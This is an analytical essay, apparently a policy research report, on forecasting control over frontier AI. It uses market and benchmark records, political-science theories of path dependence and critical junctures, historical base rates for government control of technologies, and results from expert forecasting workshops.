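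In hindsight, the CMA's comparison of models on four benchmarks looks like a good guide to the leading developers. The highest scores belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The model counts and funding figures in the same document would have misled a forecaster. Of the 160 models listed, Google and DeepMind had 51 between them and Anthropic had four, the same number as Cohere. Inflection AI had raised $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic, but within a year Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff. In the same period, Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, another well-funded start-up on the list. The CMA wrote that it had found no systematic data on users or revenue that would show which models led the market.

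The starting date also affects the result. A map from 2020 would have left out Anthropic, one of the three leaders of 2023, because the company did not yet exist.

Governance changed most at the two start-ups. OpenAI's boardroom crisis came two months after the CMA published its report. Founders still control Alphabet and Meta. Nvidia needs checking because the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196*, in late November 2026, that President Trump had intervened to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One commentator's remark is too little evidence to include on a map, but Nvidia's steady market position doesn't show who can remove its chief executive.

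In the United States, the form of regulation changed less than the government's actual power. In 2023, the CMA found no American regulation specific to these models, only voluntary commitments to test them and share information about risks. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. According to thezvi's *AI #188*, it gave the laboratories the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that Washington would still rely on voluntary commitments would have been right, but might well not have foreseen the Commerce Department's order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

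Scoring the table as four layers out of six would mean little, because the score depends on how specific the entries are. "Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing" was still true in 2026, but the more specific "Microsoft is OpenAI's only cloud supplier" was not. Forecasts about control often need specific statements, which go out of date sooner than general ones.

### Leading models, leading companies and the leading group

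The leading group can stay the same while the leader within it changes often. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records each model that beat every earlier one on release. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 there were 17 record-holders, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

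The company that holds the record often sets the next one too. Leads are therefore much longer when the record-holders, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, are grouped by company.

| Company with the record | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
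| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Still leading on 16 June 2026 | 187 |

In those two years, the record passed to a new model about a dozen times, but to a new company only five times. OpenAI held the record on 82 percent of the days.

Small differences in score affect this count. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that beat the old record, with OpenAI's scoring 155.85 and Anthropic's 155.55. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00. If Anthropic had won both near-ties, the record would have changed companies eight times instead of five. Epoch AI warns that it counts any increase as a new record, even one well within the margin of error,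 and that past scores shift when it refits the index. It has also adopted a new statistical method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents this method as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It is therefore safer to compare rankings within one edition than scores from different editions.

Later results allow a small test of three persistence forecasts that someone could have made in mid-June 2026 for mid-November: that GPT-5.5 Pro would still hold the record, that OpenAI would, and that one of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. On 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, so the first two forecasts were wrong and the third was right.

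The group still looked the same that month. All three companies released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up on the technology blog TecAdmin. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had also passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index from Artificial Analysis. But which model leads depends partly on the measure. In *AI #197*, thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but found it a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and mostly kept using an older Claude model.

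For mapping control, benchmark records show only which companies can decide whether to release one of the most capable models. A forecaster can safely name the group of companies likely to hold that power in a year, but should spread probability across them.

### More developers at the economic frontier

The market has opened up more when measured by price as well as quality. The OECD counts the developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier, the set of models that offer the highest quality available for their price. A model is not on the frontier if another is both better and cheaper. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

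A developer can reach the economic frontier with a cheap model of middling quality, so these figures do not mean that eight companies can build the most capable model. Control over the next frontier training run may not have spread at all. The increase matters more for control over deployment. A hospital that dislikes one provider's terms of use has more alternatives than it had in 2023, so each provider has less power over it.

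Open-weight models add to those alternatives, and the companies that publish the best of them have changed. In 2023 the strongest ones in the CMA's comparison came from Meta, Stability AI and an institute in the United Arab Emirates. Meta's best, Llama 2, scored 68.9 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was about eight months older, scored 70.0. The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's 2026 table come from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its parameters. The CMA had raised the possibility that developers would publish their models at first and close them later.

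Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in 2026. A single model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro. But GLM-5.2's plausible scores range from 149 to nearly 160, which corresponds to a lag of two to ten months.

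When open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, closed providers soon lose exclusive control of dangerous abilities. In a controlled test that Epoch AI reported in November, the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Increasing returns

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson uses an urn to explain why some arrangements last. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the share of red rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more draw changes the share by less than a percentage point. The share settles at a level that nobody could have predicted at the start.

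Pierson calls such a process path-dependent. Each step in one direction makes another more likely, because people have paid set-up costs, learned skills and adjusted to what others do. He thinks politics is especially prone to it, partly because those in power can change the rules to protect their position. The clause that protects the Alibaba Partnership's right to nominate directors is a corporate example.

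Nvidia fits the theory well. The CMA attributed its lead partly to its long record of making its chips work well with the software AI researchers use. Each researcher who learned to work with Nvidia's chips gave others a reason to do the same, so a forecaster in 2023 had reason to expect the lead to last.

The theory fits individual models less well. One company told the CMA that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends, so gaining users does not immediately improve it. Many customers can also switch to a competitor's model fairly easily. Increasing returns may work more slowly, through revenue that pays for the computing needed to train the next model. That would explain why the same three companies keep taking the record from one another.

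### Critical junctures

Path dependence explains why arrangements last but does little to explain when they end. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. They suggest judging how critical a juncture is by how much that likelihood rises and how long the effects last compared with the juncture itself.

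The five days in November 2023 between Sam Altman's firing and his return as OpenAI's CEO fit the definition. According to press reports, the board approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis, and Anthropic declined. If it had accepted, two of the three leading developers might have merged. Altman's return has shaped the company for about three years, over 200 times as long as the crisis lasted.

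Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a critical juncture need not end in change, because people may have a real chance to change an institution and then restore it. A table that compares only 2023 with 2026 would show such a near miss as stability. They also warn that a critical juncture for one institution may not affect others. OpenAI's crisis, for example, did not change TSMC's position.

Forecasters have to guess that a juncture is coming, without the hindsight historians have. Some opportunities for change have a date, such as the points in early 2027 when SpaceX and Anthropic can first give notice on their data-centre agreements. Others depend on a known condition. For example, the Anthropic founders' special share expires if enough of them leave. Forecasters who expect control to stay the same should be less confident about any period that contains such an opportunity.

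### Structural breaks

A structural break is a change after which relationships measured in past data no longer hold. It is hard to tell a break from an unusual event, and which one a forecaster assumes can have a large effect on the forecast.

Between February 2024 and April 2026, 17 record-holding models were released, and the US government ordered none of them off the market soon after release. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one to the number of times something happened and two to the number of opportunities. It puts the chance of such an order against a leading model at 1/19, or about 5 percent. In June 2026 the government issued one against Fable 5. If nothing fundamental had changed, the new estimate would be 2/20, or 10 percent. If the order marked a break, the earlier releases would no longer count, and the estimate would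 be 2/3, or 67 percent.

A forecaster cannot choose between 10 and 67 percent by arithmetic alone and has to ask what might have caused a break. The Commerce Department had found a legal route that it could use again, which supports the idea of a break. A personal quarrel between Anthropic and the administration would support treating the order as an exception. No public order followed the flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November. Adding those three to the cases after the supposed break lowers the higher estimate to 2/6, or 33 percent.

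### The Lucas critique

The November releases drew no public orders, but this is hard to interpret because officials now see Anthropic's models earlier as a result of the June order. The lack of orders could even mean that the government has more control.

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had measured how people responded to past policies and used the results to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people take policy into account when they decide what to do, so a new policy changes the relation the economists measured. Past data might show, for example, that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a government then raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it, and unemployment no longer falls.

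Suppose developers carry out 40 training runs a year above a computing-power threshold, and a legislature then requires a licence for every run above it. The law gives developers a reason to shrink runs to just below the threshold. If they shrink 15 of them, the licensing agency will receive 25 applications a year, not the 40 expected from the earlier count.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what limits them, assuming these stay the same when policy changes. For the licensing law, a forecaster would estimate how much performance a developer loses by shrinking a training run and how much trouble a licence causes. Both are hard to estimate, but they are more useful than a count of runs from before the law.

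Past data are still useful despite the critique. Another economist, Christopher Sims, replied in 1982 that most policy changes are ordinary variations that people already expect. The Fable 5 episode is a reasonable guide to how a developer will react if the Commerce Department sends another letter like the one in June, but a much weaker guide to the effects of a licensing law or a government takeover.

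### Forecasts that alter what they predict

A forecast can change behaviour. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example from 1948, a rumour that a sound bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In AI, a widespread belief that three companies will stay ahead could help them raise money and hire researchers, which would keep them ahead.

Other forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 40 percent chance of taking over a developer if nobody publishes a forecast. The company's investors read forecasts, and the higher the published probability, the harder they lobby against a takeover. If the published probability is p, the true probability is

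0.4 − 0.5p

Suppose that publishing a forecast p changes the true probability of an outcome to 0.4 − 0.5p. Publishing 40 percent then lowers the true probability to 20 percent, so the forecast is wrong because people believed it. A forecaster who allows for this effect would publish about 27 percent, the solution to p = 0.4 − 0.5p. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast can be right even though voters react to it, provided that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. The forecaster still has to know how strongly people will react.

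Forecasts should influence outcomes more for AI than for most elections, because a few dozen executives and officials make many of the decisions and may read the forecasts. The CMA feared that a few companies might gain an insurmountable advantage, and it meant its 2023 report to influence the market as well as describe it. The report ended with principles for keeping competition open. Eight developers have since reached the economic frontier, but that doesn't show whether the fear was mistaken or the regulators' attention helped.

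### What changes slowly for physical reasons

Some parts of the map change slowly, regardless of new policies or forecasts. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. No licence or published forecast could have replaced it with a competitor's factory within a few months. The OECD lists high fixed costs, long development times and learning by doing among the reasons chip-making stays concentrated. A forecast that control of fabrication will stay the same for two years therefore has a stronger basis than the same forecast for company boards, even if both were accurate in the past.

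A map of who controls AI computing capacity can go out of date quickly, even though that capacity consists of physical equipment. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate and nobody retires old chips, the total also grows 2.5-fold a year, and about 60 percent of the capacity in use at any moment is less than a year old.

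Control over computing capacity can therefore shift quickly if new chips go to different places. By Epoch AI's estimate, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If only half of the next year's additions went there, the American share would fall to

0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 50 = 59 percent

Almost nobody can build a new advanced chip factory in that time, but existing factories can send their chips to other buyers, and a government can redirect those chips by changing export rules.

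### Shocks that have not happened yet

Since September 2023 there has been a boardroom revolt, tighter export controls and an order against a released model, but no blockade of Taiwan, no AI-enabled attack that killed thousands of people and no bankruptcy of a large cloud company. Three years without such an event are weak evidence about how likely it is. Even an event with a 63 percent chance of happening each year would have a 5 percent chance of not happening for three years in a row. Other evidence suggests that all three events are much less likely than that.

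The record says even less about how institutions would respond. A forecast for one entry on the map can separate the two cases:

P(entry survives) = P(no shock) × P(survives without a shock) + P(shock) × P(survives a shock)

Suppose past data suggest that the entry has a 90 percent chance of surviving without a shock, and that a shock has a 10 percent chance of occurring. If the entry's chance of surviving the shock could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, the overall forecast lies between 82 and 90 percent. If the chance of a shock is 40 percent, the range widens to 58 to 90 percent. Because a shock is more likely over a longer period, a one-year forecast may be useful without knowing how institutions would behave in one, but a ten-year forecast needs evidence from technologies that have already been through a war or a disaster.

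## Historical technologies as a base rate for government control

Historians know who controlled many older technologies before and after a world war. Forecasters use such histories to find a base rate, the share of past cases in which something happened. For example, they might estimate the chance that the US government will control the first transformative AI, meaning a system that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They list past inventions that resemble it, called the reference class, decide whether the government controlled each one, and divide the number it controlled by the total. Nearly all the disagreement is about which inventions belong on the list and how to label them.

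### An estimate of 28 percent

Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, collected innovations from 1886 to 2023, including general-purpose technologies (those that spread through the whole economy), ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. In an exploratory analysis of his cases, which changed a few of the labels, 7.7 of 27.5 innovations (28 percent) counted as under US government control. The counts are fractional because several groups developed some of the technologies under different arrangements.

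In this analysis, the government controlled a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. Regulating a private developer is not enough. A joint project with a company counts if it meets this threshold, even if the government does not own all the intellectual property.

The automobile (1886) gets a label of 0, as does the laser (1960), which Theodore Maiman built at Hughes, a private company. The electronic digital computer (1943) gets 0.33, because several groups developed it. The first synthetic virus (2002) gets a 1. It was a copy of poliovirus, made by scientists at Stony Brook University with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The 1 looks too high, because a grant does not usually give the funder control over half of the important decisions.

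With so few cases, chance alone could move the result a long way. The Wilson formula gives a range for the underlying rate, where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 cases out of 28, which is close to the actual figures, p is 0.286 and the formula gives 0.31 ± 0.16, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 47 percent. The calculation assumes the cases are independent draws from one population, which is optimistic for inventions that came out of the same war or funding agency.

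The analysis also split the cases by period and by cost. The last column below gives the Wilson interval for each group. These intervals are approximate because the formula assumes whole cases.

| Group | Under US government control | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or cold war | 5.37 of 15.5 | 35% | 16–59% |
| Peace | 2.33 of 12 | 19% | 6–48% |
| Costly projects | 3 of 8 | 38% | 14–69% |
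| Cheaper projects | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% | 10–46% |

A project counts as costly if its share of GDP at the time would exceed $1 billion today. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap so much that either could be due to chance. The first difference also has several possible causes, because "war or cold war" means the two world wars and the Cold War, so the split mostly separates the middle of the twentieth century from the years before and after it. War is the analysis's preferred explanation, and a plausible one, because many of the government's projects in those years had an explicit military purpose.

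These rates can still feed a rough forecast. Suppose that the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, that 70 percent of later years are peaceful, and that there is a 56 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, within the ten years. The chance that the US government controls the first such system is then

0.56 × 35 + 0.44 × (0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 35) = 30 percent

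Assuming ten years of peace, and peace in 80 percent of later years, the estimated base rate for government control is 20 percent. It is 31 percent if the costly projects get three times the weight of the others and nothing is assumed about war.

The analysis found no clear decline in the rate of government control since the large state projects of the last century, but with only 27.5 cases over 137 years, it could easily have missed one. It also estimated that the American share of research spending among seven large economies fell from 52 percent in 1961 to 39 percent in 2020. That fall matters more for whether an American organisation develops advanced AI first than for whether that organisation is a company or a government.

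### Five classes, from 23 to 78 percent

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, presents a second dataset of 35 American innovations in five reference classes. They compiled it for a forecasting workshop, whose participants saw the data before making their final estimates.

| Reference class | What it contains | Government-led |
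|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies that came to have many uses across the economy | 40% |
| Ambitious science projects | Feasible technologies that a serious field was explicitly trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful applications | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1 percent of US GDP | 78% |
| Past AI | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23% |

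Their definition is stricter than the earlier one. In a government-led project, the government must decide when development starts and stops, and it must acquire the finished product. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give the example of a president who receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but lets the company finish and release the model. This would not count because the government never acquires the model. A law that required the company to hand over a copy afterwards would not count either. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 would also score 0, even though it took the model off the market.

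Four of the five classes are well above 28 percent, even though a stricter definition should produce lower figures. This is partly because the second dataset leaves out technologies developed abroad or internationally, such as the automobile and the steam engine. The first dataset correctly counts the automobile as a case without US government control, but that isn't evidence of how Washington treats American inventors. If, say, 60 percent of the 27.5 innovations were American, the same 7.7 cases would make up 47 percent of the American ones. The 28 percent is an estimate of how likely the US government is to control a technology wherever it is developed, while the figures for the five classes estimate how likely the government is to lead if Americans build it. To get the first probability from the second dataset, a forecaster has to multiply by the chance that Americans build the technology.

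To combine the classes, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a linear regression, which estimates how much membership in each class raises or lowers the chance of a government-led project. With equal weight on every class, the regression predicts a 59 percent chance for advanced AI, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. This differs from the simple average of the five percentages, which is 52 percent, because the regression estimates the effects of the five features together.

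The datasets also disagree about how governments organise such projects. In the first, contractors finished only 22 percent of the innovations that the government controlled. In the second, the most common forms were consortia of several laboratories and contracts with a single company. The disagreement may largely come from labelling. The first analysis counts people on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, as government employees, whatever their other affiliations, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite the same project as a model for a consortium. The form of organisation matters for AI because a government that relies on private laboratories needs their staff to cooperate, and OpenAI's employees showed their leverage in 2023 by threatening to leave. Both datasets also rest on Anderson-Samways's work, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

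### The reference-class problem

AI belongs to all five classes, and each gives a different base rate for government control. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner, and there is no statistical rule for choosing the right group. An insurer can look for people who both smoke and run, but nobody has a large sample of technologies that were general-purpose, military, very expensive and already in private hands.

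The sampling error on 8 cases out of 28 spans 32 percentage points, while switching the reference class from past AI to megaprojects moves the estimate by 55 points. Some of that gap could be chance, since the classes are small. The two percentages could come from as few as 13 past AI cases (3 of 13) and 9 megaprojects (7 of 9), which would give Wilson intervals of 8 to 50 percent and 45 to 94 percent. These barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. More data would narrow each interval but wouldn't show which class AI belongs in.

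The estimate therefore depends mostly on the weights. A forecaster who puts three-quarters of the weight on past AI and one-quarter on megaprojects gets 37 percent. Reversing the weights gives 64 percent.

Published comparisons do not help in choosing the weights, because writers pick them for different purposes. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports that Verity Harding compares AI with the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, while Waqar Zaidi compares it with aviation and atomic energy. *Engines of power* argues that military scholars often treat AI as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, and that electricity is a better comparison. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy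 how governments and institutions had handled them. Cases chosen this way are a sensible test of those proposals, but they cannot supply a base rate.

It is more useful to ask why a class has a high or low rate, and whether the reason applies to AI. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest that megaprojects are mostly government-led because a government has more money than any single private actor. This reason is currently weak for frontier AI. The megaproject threshold of 0.1 percent of US GDP is now about $30 billion, and Anthropic alone has promised three suppliers roughly nine times that amount by 2036. The 78 percent figure should therefore count for less than the cost of AI would suggest. It would count for more if investors withdrew and the companies needed public money.

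The 23 percent figure for past AI has the opposite weakness. Most historically significant models were cheap and had little immediate military value, so governments had little reason to run the projects. Companies have since hired the staff and built the data centres, which makes private development more likely to continue, but the models are also becoming more useful for attacking computer networks. Vermeer similarly concludes that the best comparison depends on how AI develops. The nuclear case is more relevant if dangerous systems require large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, while the internet is more relevant if the risks prove minimal.

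### Disputed labels

A reader of the first analysis commented that its data looked sketchy. The airplane has a 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the US government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also has a 0, although the government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. Entries range in breadth from "nanotechnology" to a single laboratory technique. The list includes the Standard Model of particle physics but not quantum mechanics, relativity or neural networks.

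The author replied that most of the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who credited the airplane to the Wright brothers, who had no ties to the government at the time. The author considered the labels approximate but reasonable on average, and said most omissions were due to a lack of time. The reader answered that by this standard the question was settled long ago for AI, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks with minimal government involvement. (Even that is debatable, since the US Navy funded Rosenblatt's perceptron.) The author conceded that a better dataset would measure control separately at each stage of a technology and weight the stages by their importance for AGI. But a mixture of stages seemed reasonable to the author, because nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge training run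 or a new combination of existing methods.

Errors can't be relied on to average out in a list this short. Changing the airplane and the genome from 0 to 1 raises the base rate from 28 to 35 percent. Decisions about scope can matter as much as labels. Anderson-Samways and Delaney exclude the Human Genome Project from their dataset because it was an international effort, while this list counts it as a case against government control, even though it was a large project in which the US government had a leading part.

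The reader's objection about stages is more serious, and better labels would not resolve it. The Wright brothers controlled the first airplane, and the US government directed much of the aircraft industry in 1943. A forecaster has to know which of these stages corresponds to the question about AI. The 0 is relevant to who will build the first AGI, but forecasting who will control AI systems twenty years after their invention requires the history of the industry.

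### Atomic energy, radio and the internet

The table follows three technologies from a starting date, which in each case is open to some argument.

| Technology | At the start | Ten years later | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy (1945) | The US government runs the whole project | The government owns the weapons and the nuclear fuel; companies can apply to run reactors | The government keeps the weapons; utilities run power reactors under licence |
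| Radio (1897) | Guglielmo Marconi's private company | Private companies | Private stations under federal licences |
| Internet (1969) | The Defense Department pays for and directs the first network | The Defense Department | Private companies run the networks; the Commerce Department oversees the system of names |

Governments controlled two of the three technologies at the start. Thirty years later, private organisations ran most of the equipment in all three, except for nuclear weapons. Three cases chosen to illustrate a point can't give a base rate, but they show that labelling each invention only once, as government or private, misses changes in who controls it.

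The US government's control of atomic energy came to depend on how it was used. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of nearly all fissionable material in the United States. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954 and the fuel in 1964, but it never let them make bombs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) generalises from such cases, arguing that governments use different means to gain control over a technology's strategic applications without owning the science behind it. This pattern fits nuclear weapons well but fits AI less easily, because a power reactor and a bomb are different machines, whereas the same AI model can write office software and look for weaknesses in a power grid.

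Control over atomic energy also spread between countries. Vermeer writes that some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on the bomb indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. President Kennedy later feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. People with excellent information thus first underestimated how far control would spread and later overestimated it. Proposals to put atomic energy under an international authority failed in the 1940s. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that a transformative technology can briefly make such ambitious plans politically possible, though most of them still fail.

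A table of snapshots can miss a great deal, as the history of radio shows. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson had the navy take over or close the country's private stations. The navy wanted to keep its monopoly in peacetime, but Congress declined, and the owners got their stations back in 1920. The takeover happened twenty years after Marconi founded his company, so it falls between two columns of the table and appears in neither. In Britain, radio manufacturers founded the BBC in 1922, and it became a public corporation in 1927. The same year, the United States set up a commission to license private broadcasters. Both countries had the same technology, so it cannot have determined who controlled broadcasting.

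Control of the internet moved slowly from government to companies. ARPA, now DARPA, paid for the first network, and the National Science Foundation later ran the main backbone and restricted commercial traffic on it. The foundation shut that backbone down in 1995 and left the traffic to private carriers. The Commerce Department kept its oversight of internet names until 2016, 47 years after the first connection. So whether the government controlled the internet in 2000 depends on which decisions count as control.

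Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, divides the life cycle of a strategic technology into emergence, commercialisation and a later phase in which the state, firms and researchers contest control. In the United States, the emergence phase lasted from 1957 to 1991 for aerospace, from 1953 to 1979 for biotechnology and from 1970 to 1980 for cryptography. She dates the start of AI's commercial phase to 2013. From this pattern, she predicted that the state would become more willing and able to control AI, using tools such as export controls, and that researchers would lose political influence.

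The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 fits the first prediction closely. The second fits events less well, since OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the dismissal of its chief executive four years after Leung wrote. Leung used three technologies, and their first phases alone lasted anywhere from ten to 34 years, so her model is better at suggesting which way control will move than when it will move.

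### What a record of transfers would need

A participant in the workshop noticed that the five reference classes contained no nationalisations. This is weak evidence that nationalisation is rare, because the dataset records who led each project until the invention, and governments have usually taken over technologies that already worked, such as radio stations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a review of past nationalisations among the research still to do.

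Such a review could record transfers of control instead of inventions. These four cases show how varied the entries would be.

| Case | What the government gained | Legal basis | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations, 1917 | The power to run or close them | Radio Act of 1912 | Owners got them back in 1920 |
| Railroads, 1917 | Operation of all except local city lines | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Owners got them back in 1920 |
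| Steel mills, 1952 | Operation for under two months | None that the Supreme Court accepted | Owners got them back after the ruling |
| Intel, 2025 | About 10 percent of the shares, without a board seat | Money from the CHIPS Act of 2022 | The government still held shares in June 2026 |

The railroad entry would also need to include why the government took control. According to the Democracy Collaborative, the government first tried to coordinate the railroads through a Railway War Board, but some companies would not work with it and a strike was looming. Wilson then took control by executive order, and Congress confirmed his decision a few months later. The takeover was due partly to the war and partly to the failure of a voluntary arrangement, and the second cause is relevant to forecasting what might follow the White House accord.

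A dataset of government control should also record whether the owners consented. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts President Truman's seizure of the steel mills against their owners' wishes with the Trump administration's stakes in companies that formally agreed, though some may have done so under duress. The Cato Institute, a think tank, estimates that the administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies through shares, warrants and "golden" shares, which can carry a veto (reported in Fortune, 2026). A dataset that coded nationalisation only as yes or no would have to count all of these stakes as nationalisation or none of them.

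For each case, then, the record should include:

- the technology, the country and the particular decision that changed hands
- who could make that decision before and after, with the dates of the transfer and of any return
- the legal basis, the event that prompted the transfer, and whether the owners agreed
- attempts that failed, such as the navy's bid to keep radio

It also needs the years in which nothing happened. A list of takeovers alone can show what they had in common but not how often they occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers follow 20 technologies for 30 years each, which makes 600 technology-years, and find six takeovers. The rate is 1 percent a year. If four of the takeovers fell in 100 technology-years of war and two in 500 of peace, the rates are 4 percent and 0.4 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one takeover of a given technology would be

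1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34 percent in war, and 1 − 0.996¹⁰ = 4 percent in peace

Unlike the 28 percent, these figures come with a time period, so a forecaster can apply them to AI companies that already exist. The forecaster would still need an estimate of how likely a war is.

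## Expert forecasts, surveys and prediction markets

Forecasters can weigh the historical record against the ways AI differs from earlier technologies. Since 2024, several organisations have collected forecasts about control over AI from workshops, surveys and prediction markets. The forecasts range from 12 to 75 percent for events that could all be described as "the government takes control of AI". Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions' deadlines and wording.

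### Whether the government will build the first system

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney held in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They asked participants to estimate the probability that the first "AIR-10" would come from a government-led project, assuming that an American project builds it by the end of 2035. AIR-10 means an AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast. One could test a candidate by giving some research teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team produced which.

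The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and revise them, traditionally until they agree. The IDEA protocol doesn't require agreement, which on such a hard question would give a false sense of certainty. The workshop went as follows:

1. The organisers explained the questions and trained participants in giving probabilities.
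2. Each participant entered a probability, a 90 percent interval and reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
3. The organisers revealed all the answers under pseudonyms, then showed the historical data, and participants could revise.
4. A facilitator led a discussion of the disagreements.
5. Participants gave final answers, and the organisers averaged them.

The average was 34 percent, with the forecasters at 28 and the policy experts at 40. The 90 percent intervals averaged 11 to 61 percent. To set the interval, each participant imagined a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and gave the range in which that forecaster's answer would probably fall. The width therefore shows how much the participants thought better information might change their estimates.

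They also divided their estimates among five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Form | What it means | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory carries out the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalisation | One company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
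| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

Four participants favoured the consortium because the government would not have to pick a winner among the companies. Four thought that government laboratories were too far behind in staff and computing to catch up. The figure for nationalisation is low partly because of how the outcomes were defined. If the government took over a company before the final training run began, the project would count as a government laboratory project. A contract that a company signed under heavy pressure would still count as voluntary.

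The participants gave a 46 percent chance that the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency would run a government-led project, if there is one. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16 percent chance that one of those agencies controls the first AIR-10, again assuming that an American project builds it by 2035.

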